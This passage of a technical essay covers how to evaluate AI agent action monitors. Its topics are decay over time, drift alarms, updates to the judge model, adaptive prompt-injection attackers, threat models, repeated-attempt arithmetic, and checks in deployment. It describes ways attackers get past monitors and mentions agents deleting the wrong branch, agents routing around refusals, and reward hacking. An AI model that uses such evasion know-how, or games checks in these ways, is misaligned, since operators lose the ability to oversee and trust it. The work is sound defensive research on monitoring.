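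Breaking the third rule can hide the decay. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the time-ordered F1 was 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, only slightly below their cross-validation scores of 0.98 and 0.97. But flagging every app would give an F1 of 0.95 at that ratio.

These older scores can't predict how fast an agent monitor will decay, and newer results vary widely. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), average accuracy at identifying types of Android malware was 75% with a random split and 56% with a split by time. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found a much smaller effect for network intrusions. Two tree-based detectors still caught at least 99.5% of known attacks in the later part of the recordings. However, a threshold set for 1% false positives on earlier traffic gave 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic, so the false alarm rate rose by about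 half.

### Area under time

A single score for the whole test period can't show whether performance is falling. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate a measure *f*, such as F1, separately for each of *N* successive periods, and summarize the results as the area under time:

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2

The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. The result is the average height of the line that joins the scores, and it equals 1 for a detector that is perfect throughout.

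Suppose a company trains a monitor on cases up to December and then leaves it alone. In the next four quarters, its recall is 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%. The averages of neighboring quarters are 85%, 70% and 55%, so

AUT = (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70

Another monitor, with recalls of 76%, 74%, 72% and 70%, has an AUT of 0.73. The decaying monitor would score 14 points higher in a first-quarter test, although the steadier one is better over the year.

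Pendlebury and colleagues found a similar reversal. DREBIN did better than a deep-learning detector for the first few months, but over 24 months its AUT was 0.58 and the deep-learning detector's was 0.64. The two had performed about equally well in cross-validation.

AUT does not reflect the direction of change. If the first monitor's recall had risen from 50% to 90% through the same values, its AUT would still be 0.70. Developers should therefore also report every period's score and pay most attention to the latest. Cumulative scores can hide the direction of change too. If each quarter has the same number of unsafe cases, the first monitor's recall for the year is 70%, even though it catches only half of the unsafe cases by the end.

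### A design for action monitors

For each agent trajectory, testers should record when the agent's model and each tool version came into use, when the session took place, and when someone first discovered the attack, if there is one. When splitting the data by date, they should use the latest of these, because the trajectory could not have existed earlier.

Attack dates are the hardest to establish. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) simulates how a jailbreak guard's knowledge grows by adding attacks in the order that papers about them appeared. This order is easy to reproduce, but attackers may have used a method long before anyone published it. A company that keeps incident logs can date each attack by its first appearance in the logs or in a paper, whichever is earlier.

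The first TESSERACT rule also applies to pretraining, so the test windows should begin after the training data of the monitor's language model ends.

Testers can then freeze the monitor's model, prompt and threshold and run it on each later window. Each window needs enough unsafe cases to reveal a change. With 50 per quarter, a fall in recall from 90% to 80% could easily be due to chance. The windows don't have to match the real ratio of safe to unsafe cases, because testers can calculate precision from each window's error rates and estimated prevalence.

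If recall falls, testers can help find the reason by staging old attacks on the new agent and new attacks on the old agent. If the monitor misses new attacks on both agents but still catches old ones, the change in attacks is the likely cause. Testers still need group splits, because a later window may contain copies of older cases.

An operator would update the monitor over the course of a year, so the next stage repeats the test with those updates. Holzinger and Colletti arrange such results in a temporal drift matrix, in which each row is a version of the monitor trained on all data up to some date and each column is a test period. The table extends the earlier example to show recall for a monitor that the company could retrain each quarter.

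| Trained on labels up to | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| March | – | 86% | 70% | 58% |
| June | – | – | 82% | 70% |
| September | – | – | – | 84% |

The top row shows the frozen monitor. If the company retrains the monitor every quarter with up-to-date labels, recall is 90%, 86%, 82% and 84%, for an AUT of 0.85. If labels for cases after December take an extra quarter to arrive, the company is always one version behind, and recall is 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%. AUT falls to 0.77, and more than half the benefit of retraining is lost.

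Such delays are realistic, since a user may not notice for weeks that an agent deleted the wrong branch. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Their own test used settled labels, which an operator at the start of 2015 would not yet have had for many 2014 apps. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a process's earlier activity stays in the training set even if the process is later labeled malicious, because removing it would use knowledge from the test period.

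Every update, including a new prompt or threshold, has to follow the same rule. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the malware study, reports that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

### What researchers have measured

No one appears to have published a test that builds an action monitor from older agent trajectories and scores it on newer ones. The gap extends to agent research in general. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and only 14 were mainly about whether results stay valid over time. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious add-on instructions for agents, splits its cases at random, by structure and by source, but not by date.

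*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) used the nearest substitute for real agent trajectories, simulated ones in which tool outputs became noisier and tasks harder partway through. After the change, the rate of harmful failures was 10.4% for a safeguard that checked only final answers, 1.3% for one that checked whole trajectories, and 0.6% for one that also adjusted to drift. These safeguards intervened in 57%, 64% and 68% of cases, respectively, so some of the improvement may come from intervening more.

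The best evidence from dated attacks concerns chatbot prompts. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own outputs as labels. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as with human labels, while the frozen detector caught 95.8%. This worked because the detector started out accurate and the attacks changed slowly. When the researchers started with only one week of human labels and retrained monthly, the self-labeled detector caught 95.6% at a 0.3% false-positive rate. The frozen detector caught 95.5%, and the one retrained with human labels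 caught 99.8%.

Self-labeling also failed on a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested suffixes generated by two automated search methods that were missing from the training data. The retrained detector caught only 12% of prompts from one method and 9% from the other. An operator who relied on self-labels would have added most of these attacks to the training data labeled as safe.

The dates in this study are partly artificial. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, which the researchers sampled for each day according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. The detector also used Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so its pretraining data may have included jailbreaks from the test period. The real decay could therefore be faster than the decay the study measured.

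A result from agent benchmarks is more encouraging, but it addresses a different question. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark started with 50 agents in October 2025 and gained 51 over the next 105 days. The study ranked the later agents using only tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time. This ranking had a correlation of 0.975 with the full benchmark's ranking (1 means identical).

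Score predictions were less stable than ranking predictions. Ndzomga compared the best task subsets across eight benchmarks, with and without keeping to date order. Keeping to date order lowered the rank correlation from 0.95 to 0.90, but lowered *R*², which measures how well the subsets predicted scores, from 0.90 to 0.71. This suggests that a small set of tasks can remain useful for comparing agents for a few months. It doesn't show that the agents' own ranking stayed the same, or that the result applies to monitors, which also need a threshold that still works.

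### When the monitor's own model changes

Several studies of language models as judges show how much a model update can change verdicts. The models judged papers, proposals and essays, but they are built like prompted monitors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, while keeping the same prompt and threshold, changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so no new threshold could have restored the old selection.

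In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of papers that a model accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed at most five verdicts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates and found that each one changed the judge's severity, but in no consistent direction, so a developer can't correct for updates with a standard adjustment.

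Classifiers that read another model's internal representations may also fail when that model is updated. In *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on two small Qwen models' embeddings of online comments, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifiers had confidence above 0.8 in 72% of their wrong verdicts.

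The noise may be much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe the critical level, 0.02, as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds an independent error of that size in each of at least 896 dimensions. For 896 dimensions, the total error is about 0.6 times the length of the embedding (0.02 × √896), enough to rotate it by about 30 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may have different effects. The study is a good reason to retest such a classifier after every update, but it can't be used to predict how much a real update would harm the classifier.

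A prompt can change even when the model doesn't, because some models' software automatically inserts today's date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six open models on four benchmarks and found that switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether an answer was correct in a median of 6.6% of cases. Accuracy moved by only 2.3 points, because most of the changes canceled out. The date also affected whether a monitor of a model's activations raised an alarm. None of the 11 evaluation systems they examined fixes the date by default, so testers who replay old trajectories should fix and record it.

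Because changes can cancel out, developers should compare individual verdicts as well as error rates. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of cases on which two consecutive versions disagree:

*D* = *P*(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Suppose the old version catches 90 of 100 attacks. The new one misses five of those 90 but catches five that the old one missed. Recall is still 90%, but *D* is 10%, and the five new misses may all be attacks that delete data. *RADE* advises testing each update on a permanent set of old cases and on a fresh set of shifted ones.

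### Drift alarms and their blind spots

A drift alarm watches live traffic for signs that an old test result no longer applies. Most alarms work without labels, for example by tracking tool coverage, the monitor's scores or the share of sessions it flags. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − *k*)

Here *xₜ* is the latest measurement and *k* is a level slightly above normal. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a limit. Suppose a monitor normally flags 2% of each day's sessions, *k* is 3% and the limit is 5 points. If the rate rises to 5%, *S* grows by 2 points a day and the alarm sounds on the third day. If the rate rises only to 3%, *S* doesn't grow, so the alarm doesn't sound.

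The flag rate is a poor measure of missed attacks. Suppose the monitor from the earlier precision example screens 10,000 sessions every day and raises nine correct alerts and about 200 false ones. If attackers switch to a method that it always misses, the daily total falls only from about 209 alerts to about 200. Chance often moves that total by 14 or more, so nobody would notice from the flag rate that recall had dropped to zero.

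Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to fill this gap by estimating how likely each verdict is to be wrong. They train simple probes on a safety classifier's internal state, one for cases the classifier labels safe and another for cases it labels unsafe. CUSUM tests then raise an alarm when verdicts that look doubtful become more common.

The main experiment used Llama Guard 3 on a dataset of prompts and responses. It simulated ten attack campaigns by gradually adding cases from harm categories absent from the probes' training data. The alarm detected all ten campaigns in each of ten repetitions. Retraining the probes on a limited number of newly labeled cases after an alarm restored performance to within a set tolerance in 79 of 100 episodes. With no limit on labels, it did so in 87.

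The drift came from the same dataset and involved no agent actions. The campaigns were also large, reaching a median of 11.5% of traffic before the alarm sounded. An attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic might never trigger the alarm. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal state, and Sandoval and Topcu note that it can miss changes that leave the number of doubtful verdicts the same.

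An alarm based only on traffic and the monitor's verdicts cannot detect a change in policy. If a new policy forbids a kind of email that used to be allowed, the monitor's inputs and scores may stay the same, and only labels made under the new policy can reveal the errors.

An alarm can also sound because the monitor has changed rather than the traffic. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled cases that the monitor regularly rescores. New traffic can't affect the scores on these cases, so if they move, the monitor must have changed. In tests on chatbot answers, the method correctly identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Anchors can't reveal a change that affects only kinds of cases missing from the set.

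Li also found that a common way of checking for drift, testing at the 5% significance level after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. False alarms accumulate over repeated checks, as they do over the steps of a session.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set to sound when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, no matter how often someone checks. Watching several measures at once requires a higher threshold.

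### When a test result should expire

A known change usually invalidates only part of an old result. Which part the operator has to redo depends on whether the change affects the inputs, the prevalence, the labels or the monitor itself.

| Event | What to do before relying on the old result |
|---|---|
| Only the prevalence changes | Recalculate precision from the old error rates |
| The policy changes | Relabel the old cases, and rerun the monitor if its prompt includes the policy |
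| The monitor's model or prompt changes | Rerun it on the old cases and set the threshold again on validation data |
| The agent's model, tools or tasks change | Collect new safe and unsafe cases |
| A new kind of attack appears | Add examples to the test and measure recall on them separately |
| An alarm sounds for no known reason | Check the anchors, then label a fresh random sample |

Results also need an age limit, because some changes go unnoticed. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested how well old scores predicted the later performance of fixed language models. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with dated problems, the error in predicting the next month's score was more than twice as large with a 12-month-old score as with a one-month-old score. Using only the latest score, instead of the average of all past scores, reduced the error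 by 45%. Across other datasets, the error grew smoothly with age, so there was no obvious point at which to set the limit.

These were language models doing ordinary tasks, and monitors that face attackers may go out of date faster. An operator can use the monitor's own history to decide how long test results stay valid. In the four-quarter example, using the frozen monitor's last score to predict its recall one quarter later gives errors of 10, 20 and 10 points, or 13 on average. Predicting two quarters ahead gives an error of 30 points both times. If the company can accept an average error of 15 points, its test results should expire after one quarter.

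## Testing against attackers who adapt

Even a test set renewed every quarter contains only attacks that someone has already made. A real attacker can study the monitor and choose an attack it misses. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that researchers have measured how well defenses resist a known set of attacks and treated the result as a measure of how well they resist real attackers.

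The two quantities have different formulas. Let *miss*(*x*) be 1 if the monitor fails to flag attack *x*, and let *A* be the set of changes an attacker can make to it. Then

fixed miss rate = (1/*n*) Σ *miss*(*xᵢ*)

adaptive miss rate = (1/*n*) Σ max over *a* in *A* of *miss*(*a*(*xᵢ*))

If *A* includes leaving the attack unchanged, the adaptive rate is at least as high as the fixed one, and it can be far higher. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the strongest existing attack on an agent succeeded 11% of the time, while one developed for that agent's model succeeded 81% of the time.

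Few evaluations of agent monitors measure the adaptive rate. Only one of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers, and in their own experiments they assume the attacker doesn't adapt. In the older security literature, Arp and colleagues found that more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

### Stating the threat model

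A threat model specifies which attackers a monitor is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The paper describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an action monitor, it helps to divide capabilities into access, feedback and number of attempts. The table gives an example for a company whose agent answers customers' email.

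| Element | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harmful action the attacker wants | Sending customer records to an outside address |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the agent and monitor | The monitor's design and instructions |
| Access | What the attacker can write or change | The text of incoming emails |
| Feedback | What the attacker learns from each attempt | Whether the records arrived |
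| Attempts | How often the attacker can try | 20 live emails, with unlimited practice on a copy |

Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence may still depend on a small secret, as encryption depends on a key. But the defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A monitor's instructions are a poor choice for this secret, because the defender would have to test the monitor again after replacing them.

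An attacker's access determines which of the monitor's inputs they control. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, the attacker writes some of the tool results and so influences their length, the feature the behavioral model relied on most. The model's scores on fixed attacks may poorly predict how it performs against an attacker who knows this.

A test should set separate limits on an attacker's practice and live attempts, because a company can restrict how many emails a stranger sends but not how long the stranger practises on a similar system at home.

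*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with an unusually explicit threat model. Participants controlled a fixed part of one document, email or web page. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action to cause, but they had to cause it within a single agent turn. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

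Dziemian and colleagues call these results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because real attackers usually know less than the participants did. That is a reasonable point about knowledge, but the rates average over participants of very different skill, so an expert's success rate could be well above 8.5%.

### Running an adaptive test

Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers who have finished a defence try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because the attacks' makers tuned those settings against other defences.

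Even an evaluation that includes adaptive attacks can miss a defence's weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences for classifiers, most of them for images. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, yet the researchers got past all 13 defences. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. The researchers chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

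Their method also applies to action monitors, although most of their techniques don't. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down hypotheses about why it might fail, tried the simplest attack first and revised the hypotheses after each result. They concluded that nobody can fully automate this work, because no single strategy would have beaten every defence.

The case for human testers may be even stronger with language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that people found worse failures than automated searches did, the reverse of what happened with image classifiers. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, so a careful test would use both people and automated searches.

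A test of an action monitor could follow these steps:

1. Fix the monitor, its threshold and the threat model.
2. Give the testers everything that the threat model allows the attacker to know, and a copy of the system for practice.
3. Have them develop attacks on some of the tasks and record what they tried, including what failed.
4. Run the finished attacks, along with the old fixed ones, on tasks they haven't used.
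5. Check that each attack which got past the monitor did the intended harm.

Testers need the fourth step because they can overfit too. CAISI developed its attacks on a random subset of one environment's tasks and tested them on the rest. The attacks also worked in three other environments, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need detailed knowledge of a particular workplace.

### A changed attack must still do harm

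If rewriting an attack makes it harmless, the monitor should let it through. Suppose a monitor allows 30 of 100 rewritten attacks, but 12 of those 30 no longer work. Excluding those 12, its miss rate is 18 out of 88, or about 20%, instead of 30%.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on a realistic attack. The constraints were developed mainly for malware, but each has a counterpart for agents.

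- **Available transformations.** The attacker may make only changes that the threat model permits, such as rewording an email but not the user's request.
- **Preserved semantics.** The changed attack must have the same harmful effect.
- **Plausibility.** It must look normal to anyone who inspects it. If nobody reads the agent's incoming email, this constraint may not apply.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** It must survive whatever the software does before the model reads the text, such as shortening long documents.

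No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues count semantics as preserved if both versions pass a set of automated tests. For an agent, testers can run the session in a sandbox and check what changed, such as whether the money reached the attacker's account. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

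Using a language model to judge harm is riskier, because it may make the same mistakes as the monitor. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence built like the judge can get a nearly perfect score without working well.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If a monitor misses each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, then

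chance of at least one miss in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵏ*

If a monitor misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Real attempts don't follow this formula closely. Narisetty and colleagues cite the rates at which Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a coding agent, obeyed injections from an automated adaptive attacker. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor's misses.

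| Attempts | Measured success | Success if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated attacks on five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had had the same, independent chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%.

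Differences in difficulty can explain such a gap, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show. If case *i* has its own miss rate *rᵢ*, the average chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *rᵢ*)*ᵏ*

Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of missing each attack in one half of the test set and always catches those in the other half. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the average chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts at the same attack is 44%, instead of the 64% it would be if every attack had a 5% miss rate. It can't exceed 50% however many attempts are made. In data on repeated attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the chance of at least one success on an individual request rose as expected for independent attempts with a fixed success rate. The average across requests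 rose more slowly because a few requests almost never succeeded.

Evaluators should therefore repeat attempts on each case and report results for several values of *k*, instead of extrapolating from the average for one attempt. Ten attempts per case aren't many, because a monitor that catches all ten could still miss that attack 26% of the time.

Other kinds of dependence can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, 20 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the twentieth attempt than on the first.

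An attacker's chance of success also depends on what happens after a flag. In Claude Code, three refusals in a row stop the agent and bring in the user. If the user then ends the session, and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt, the attacker has a 14% chance of getting an attempt through before the session ends. An attacker who can start new sessions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through over 20 of them. Blocking the sender across all sessions after the first flag would reduce this to 5%.

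Strict responses also have a cost, because a single false alarm can then end a safe session or block a legitimate sender.

Repetition can also help the defender. If a monitor misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker will set off an average of 19 flags before the first miss. An auditor who reads those flags may identify the attacker before an attempt succeeds, or soon after. A test should therefore record how many flags come before each success.

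### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A single successful attack proves that a monitor has a weakness, but failed attacks cannot prove that it has none, however many are tried. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes this asymmetry as inherent in computer security.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a monitor is strong when the tester is more skilled. Suppose a monitor is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the tester can never beat a strong one. If the tester would beat a weak monitor 20% of the time, a failed attack raises the probability that the monitor is strong from 50% to only 56%. If the tester would beat a weak monitor 90% of the time, the probability rises to 91%.

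Narisetty and colleagues got an inconclusive result when they tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack the researchers designed against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker could have used AgentDojo's attacks instead, so the lower figure suggests that the new attack was weak, unless the difference was due to chance. The researchers say that their small test, which used one attack template and one small model, is consistent with Progent being a harder target but doesn't establish it.

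Comparing results across attacks and systems can reveal a poorly run test. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that adaptive attacks do better than non-adaptive ones, that attackers with more knowledge or freedom do at least as well as those with less, and that a new attack succeeds against systems known to be weak. For an action monitor, testers should also confirm that the attack works when the monitor is off.

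*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more direct test of whether an attack can find weaknesses. The researchers altered image classifiers so that each was certain to have a weakness, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack did not reliably find the weakness. Later attacks had already beaten nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers beat the other two.

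A monitoring team could make a copy of its monitor that ignores one type of harmful action and give it to the testers without saying what is wrong. If they don't find the gap, their failure to beat the real monitor is weak evidence that it has no gaps. The team should also try random variations of known attacks on the copy, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with images, because a gap that random attempts can find is too easy to be a useful test. Even a hard planted gap may be easier to find than a natural one, so testers who find it could still miss gaps in the real monitor.

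### What to report

Evaluators should separate results by what the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets. This table uses invented miss rates for a monitor with a fixed threshold and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attacker | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Worst attack family, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only published attacks | 4% | 9% | 12% | 20% |
| Knows that a monitor exists | 6% | 21% | 38% | 45% |
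| Knows its design and instructions | 11% | 37% | 62% | 71% |

The last column is there because attackers can choose the attack family that works best. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), an attacker succeeds if any one attack works, so evaluators need a wide range of existing and adapted attacks.

Even the success rate of the strongest attack family can understate the problem, since the best attack may differ from case to case. Suppose each of three families gets past the monitor on 10 of 100 cases. An attacker who can try all three succeeds on 10% of cases if the families succeed on the same ten, but on 30% if there is no overlap. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each case before averaging.

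Averages can also hide differences in harm. The five malicious tasks in CAISI's test ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high one on the email task.

An evaluation needs to measure false alarms and misses at the same threshold. *PromptSleuth* (2025) tested eight defences on attacks of increasing difficulty. At the easy level, one defence had no false alarms but missed every attack. At the hard level, several flagged 83% to 90% of safe cases and still missed 31% to 38% of attacks. A developer who lowers the threshold after a poor result on an adaptive test has to measure false alarms again before reporting any improvement.

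### Private attack sets and their renewal

Publishing attacks makes a result easy to check, but it also lets developers tune their monitors to those attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released the competition's scenarios and software, withheld most of the attacks, and offered to run the full set of 2,679 on request. The 95 attacks they published had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models, so every closed model in the competition would get a perfect score on a test that used only those 95.

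Each participating lab received the withheld attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Sharing them helps the labs fix weaknesses, but if a lab trains on them, its models may do better on the full set than they would against new attackers. Later results should separate attacks the developer has seen from attacks it hasn't.

A private set also loses value each time a developer uses it. If the keeper returns a verdict for every case, the developer can work out what to change. The keeper can slow this down by returning only overall rates and limiting the number of submissions.

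Renewing the attack set regularly addresses both problems. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Because a new set may be harder or easier than the old one, evaluators should also run the previous version of the monitor on it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a change in score comes from the monitor or the attacks.

Evaluators should collect new attacks by testing the most robust systems available. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reports that attacks which worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The number of successful attacks also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition, and participants showed no sign of running out. Even a large private set of attacks is therefore only a small sample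 of what attackers could find.

### Worst cases and ordinary errors need separate scores

Adaptive tests don't predict how often a monitor will err in ordinary use. An agent that deletes the wrong branch by mistake hasn't searched for a deletion that the monitor will miss, so the monitor's miss rate on a representative sample of such mistakes is the right estimate.

But that average can't replace an adaptive test. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who knows where to look could cause it every time.

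Statistical forecasts can extend ordinary testing to rarer failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test query produces a bad output to predict how risk will grow over many more queries. The method relies on future queries resembling past ones, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users but not for attackers who change their methods.

Combining the two scores would lead to bad choices. Suppose monitor A misses 2% of ordinary mistakes and 60% of adaptive attacks, while monitor B misses 8% of the mistakes and 20% of the attacks. Monitor B has the lower average miss rate, 14% against 31%. But monitor A is better for an agent that works only on trusted internal files, because ordinary mistakes are the likely problem there and it misses a quarter as many. Monitor B is probably better for an agent that reads email from strangers.

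## Checking the test score against deployment

A benchmark miss rate, whether for ordinary mistakes or determined attackers, is a forecast that a company can check only by measuring the monitor in deployment. This is harder than running a benchmark because live traffic has no labels. Reviewers usually look only at what the monitor flags, so they learn about its false alarms but not about the harms it misses. The table compares three ways to learn more.

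| Method | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the monitor on live traffic without letting it act | Number of alerts, precision, false-positive rate | Recall, or how agents respond to a refusal |
| Insert known unsafe cases | How many of those cases the whole process catches, and how fast | How common real harms are, or recall on other kinds of harm |
| Audit a random sample of unflagged sessions | Number of missed harms, and therefore recall | Harms that leave no trace in the record |

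### Silent trials

In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, the monitor scores live actions but doesn't block them or show the agent its verdicts. Permission prompts and other existing safeguards stay in place, and reviewers label whatever the monitor flags. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 sessions, and nine of the 200 are unsafe. Its precision is 4.5%. The other 191 are false alarms, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.9%. The exact number of safe sessions is unknown, but the rate rounds to 1.9% whether the monitor missed no unsafe sessions or 50.

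Several monitors can run silently on the same sessions, and reviewers can reuse a label when more than one monitor flags the same session. If the developer keeps each monitor's scores, reviewers can also work out what a higher threshold would have done, but a lower threshold would flag sessions that nobody has labeled.

### What blocking hides

When the monitor starts to block commands, the company gains protection but loses information, because a blocked command has no outcome and reviewers have to judge what it would have done. A refusal also changes the rest of the session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex, which finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the monitor's refusals. If an agent instead tries to delete the same branch three times,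 the log contains three blocks, but the monitor prevented at most one loss.

Differences between monitored and unmonitored sessions in ordinary use may not come from the monitor, because users choose which mode to work in. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the monitor handles approval. The two groups of users may have given their agents different work.

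These percentages also cover only the sessions that the pipeline flagged. If it had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have affected 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have had the higher rate instead.

Random assignment gives a fairer comparison. A company can let the monitor block actions in a random half of its low-risk sessions and only record the monitor's verdicts in the other half. The recorded-only sessions show what follows a flagged action when nothing stops it. The company can't responsibly do this with irreversible actions, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

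A sandbox can fill some of that gap by running the command on a copy of the system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that does this and then reads a short report of the command's effects. In two test cases, auto mode had allowed commands that did exactly what the user requested but also had hidden side effects. A deployment tool also replaced a source code file with a comment, and a database migration also dropped three tables. A human auditor who read only the commands could easily have made the same mistake. The effects reports were short enough for auditors to realistically read, with a median size of 0.9 KB, against 62.5 KB for the raw traces. But a sandbox can't reproduce every effect, such as what a stranger does with a leaked password.

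### Inserting known cases

Inserted cases measure recall directly, though only on harms the operator has thought of. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) used them to test a detector of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing the work. The researchers took runs the detector had cleared and inserted the correct answer. In 38 runs, nothing the agent had done or read could account for the answer, and the detector flagged 36 of them (95% interval 82% to 99%). In 45 control runs, code the agent had executed wrote the answer, and the detector flagged two. Without the controls, the researchers could not have ruled out that the detector was reacting to the presence of a correct answer.

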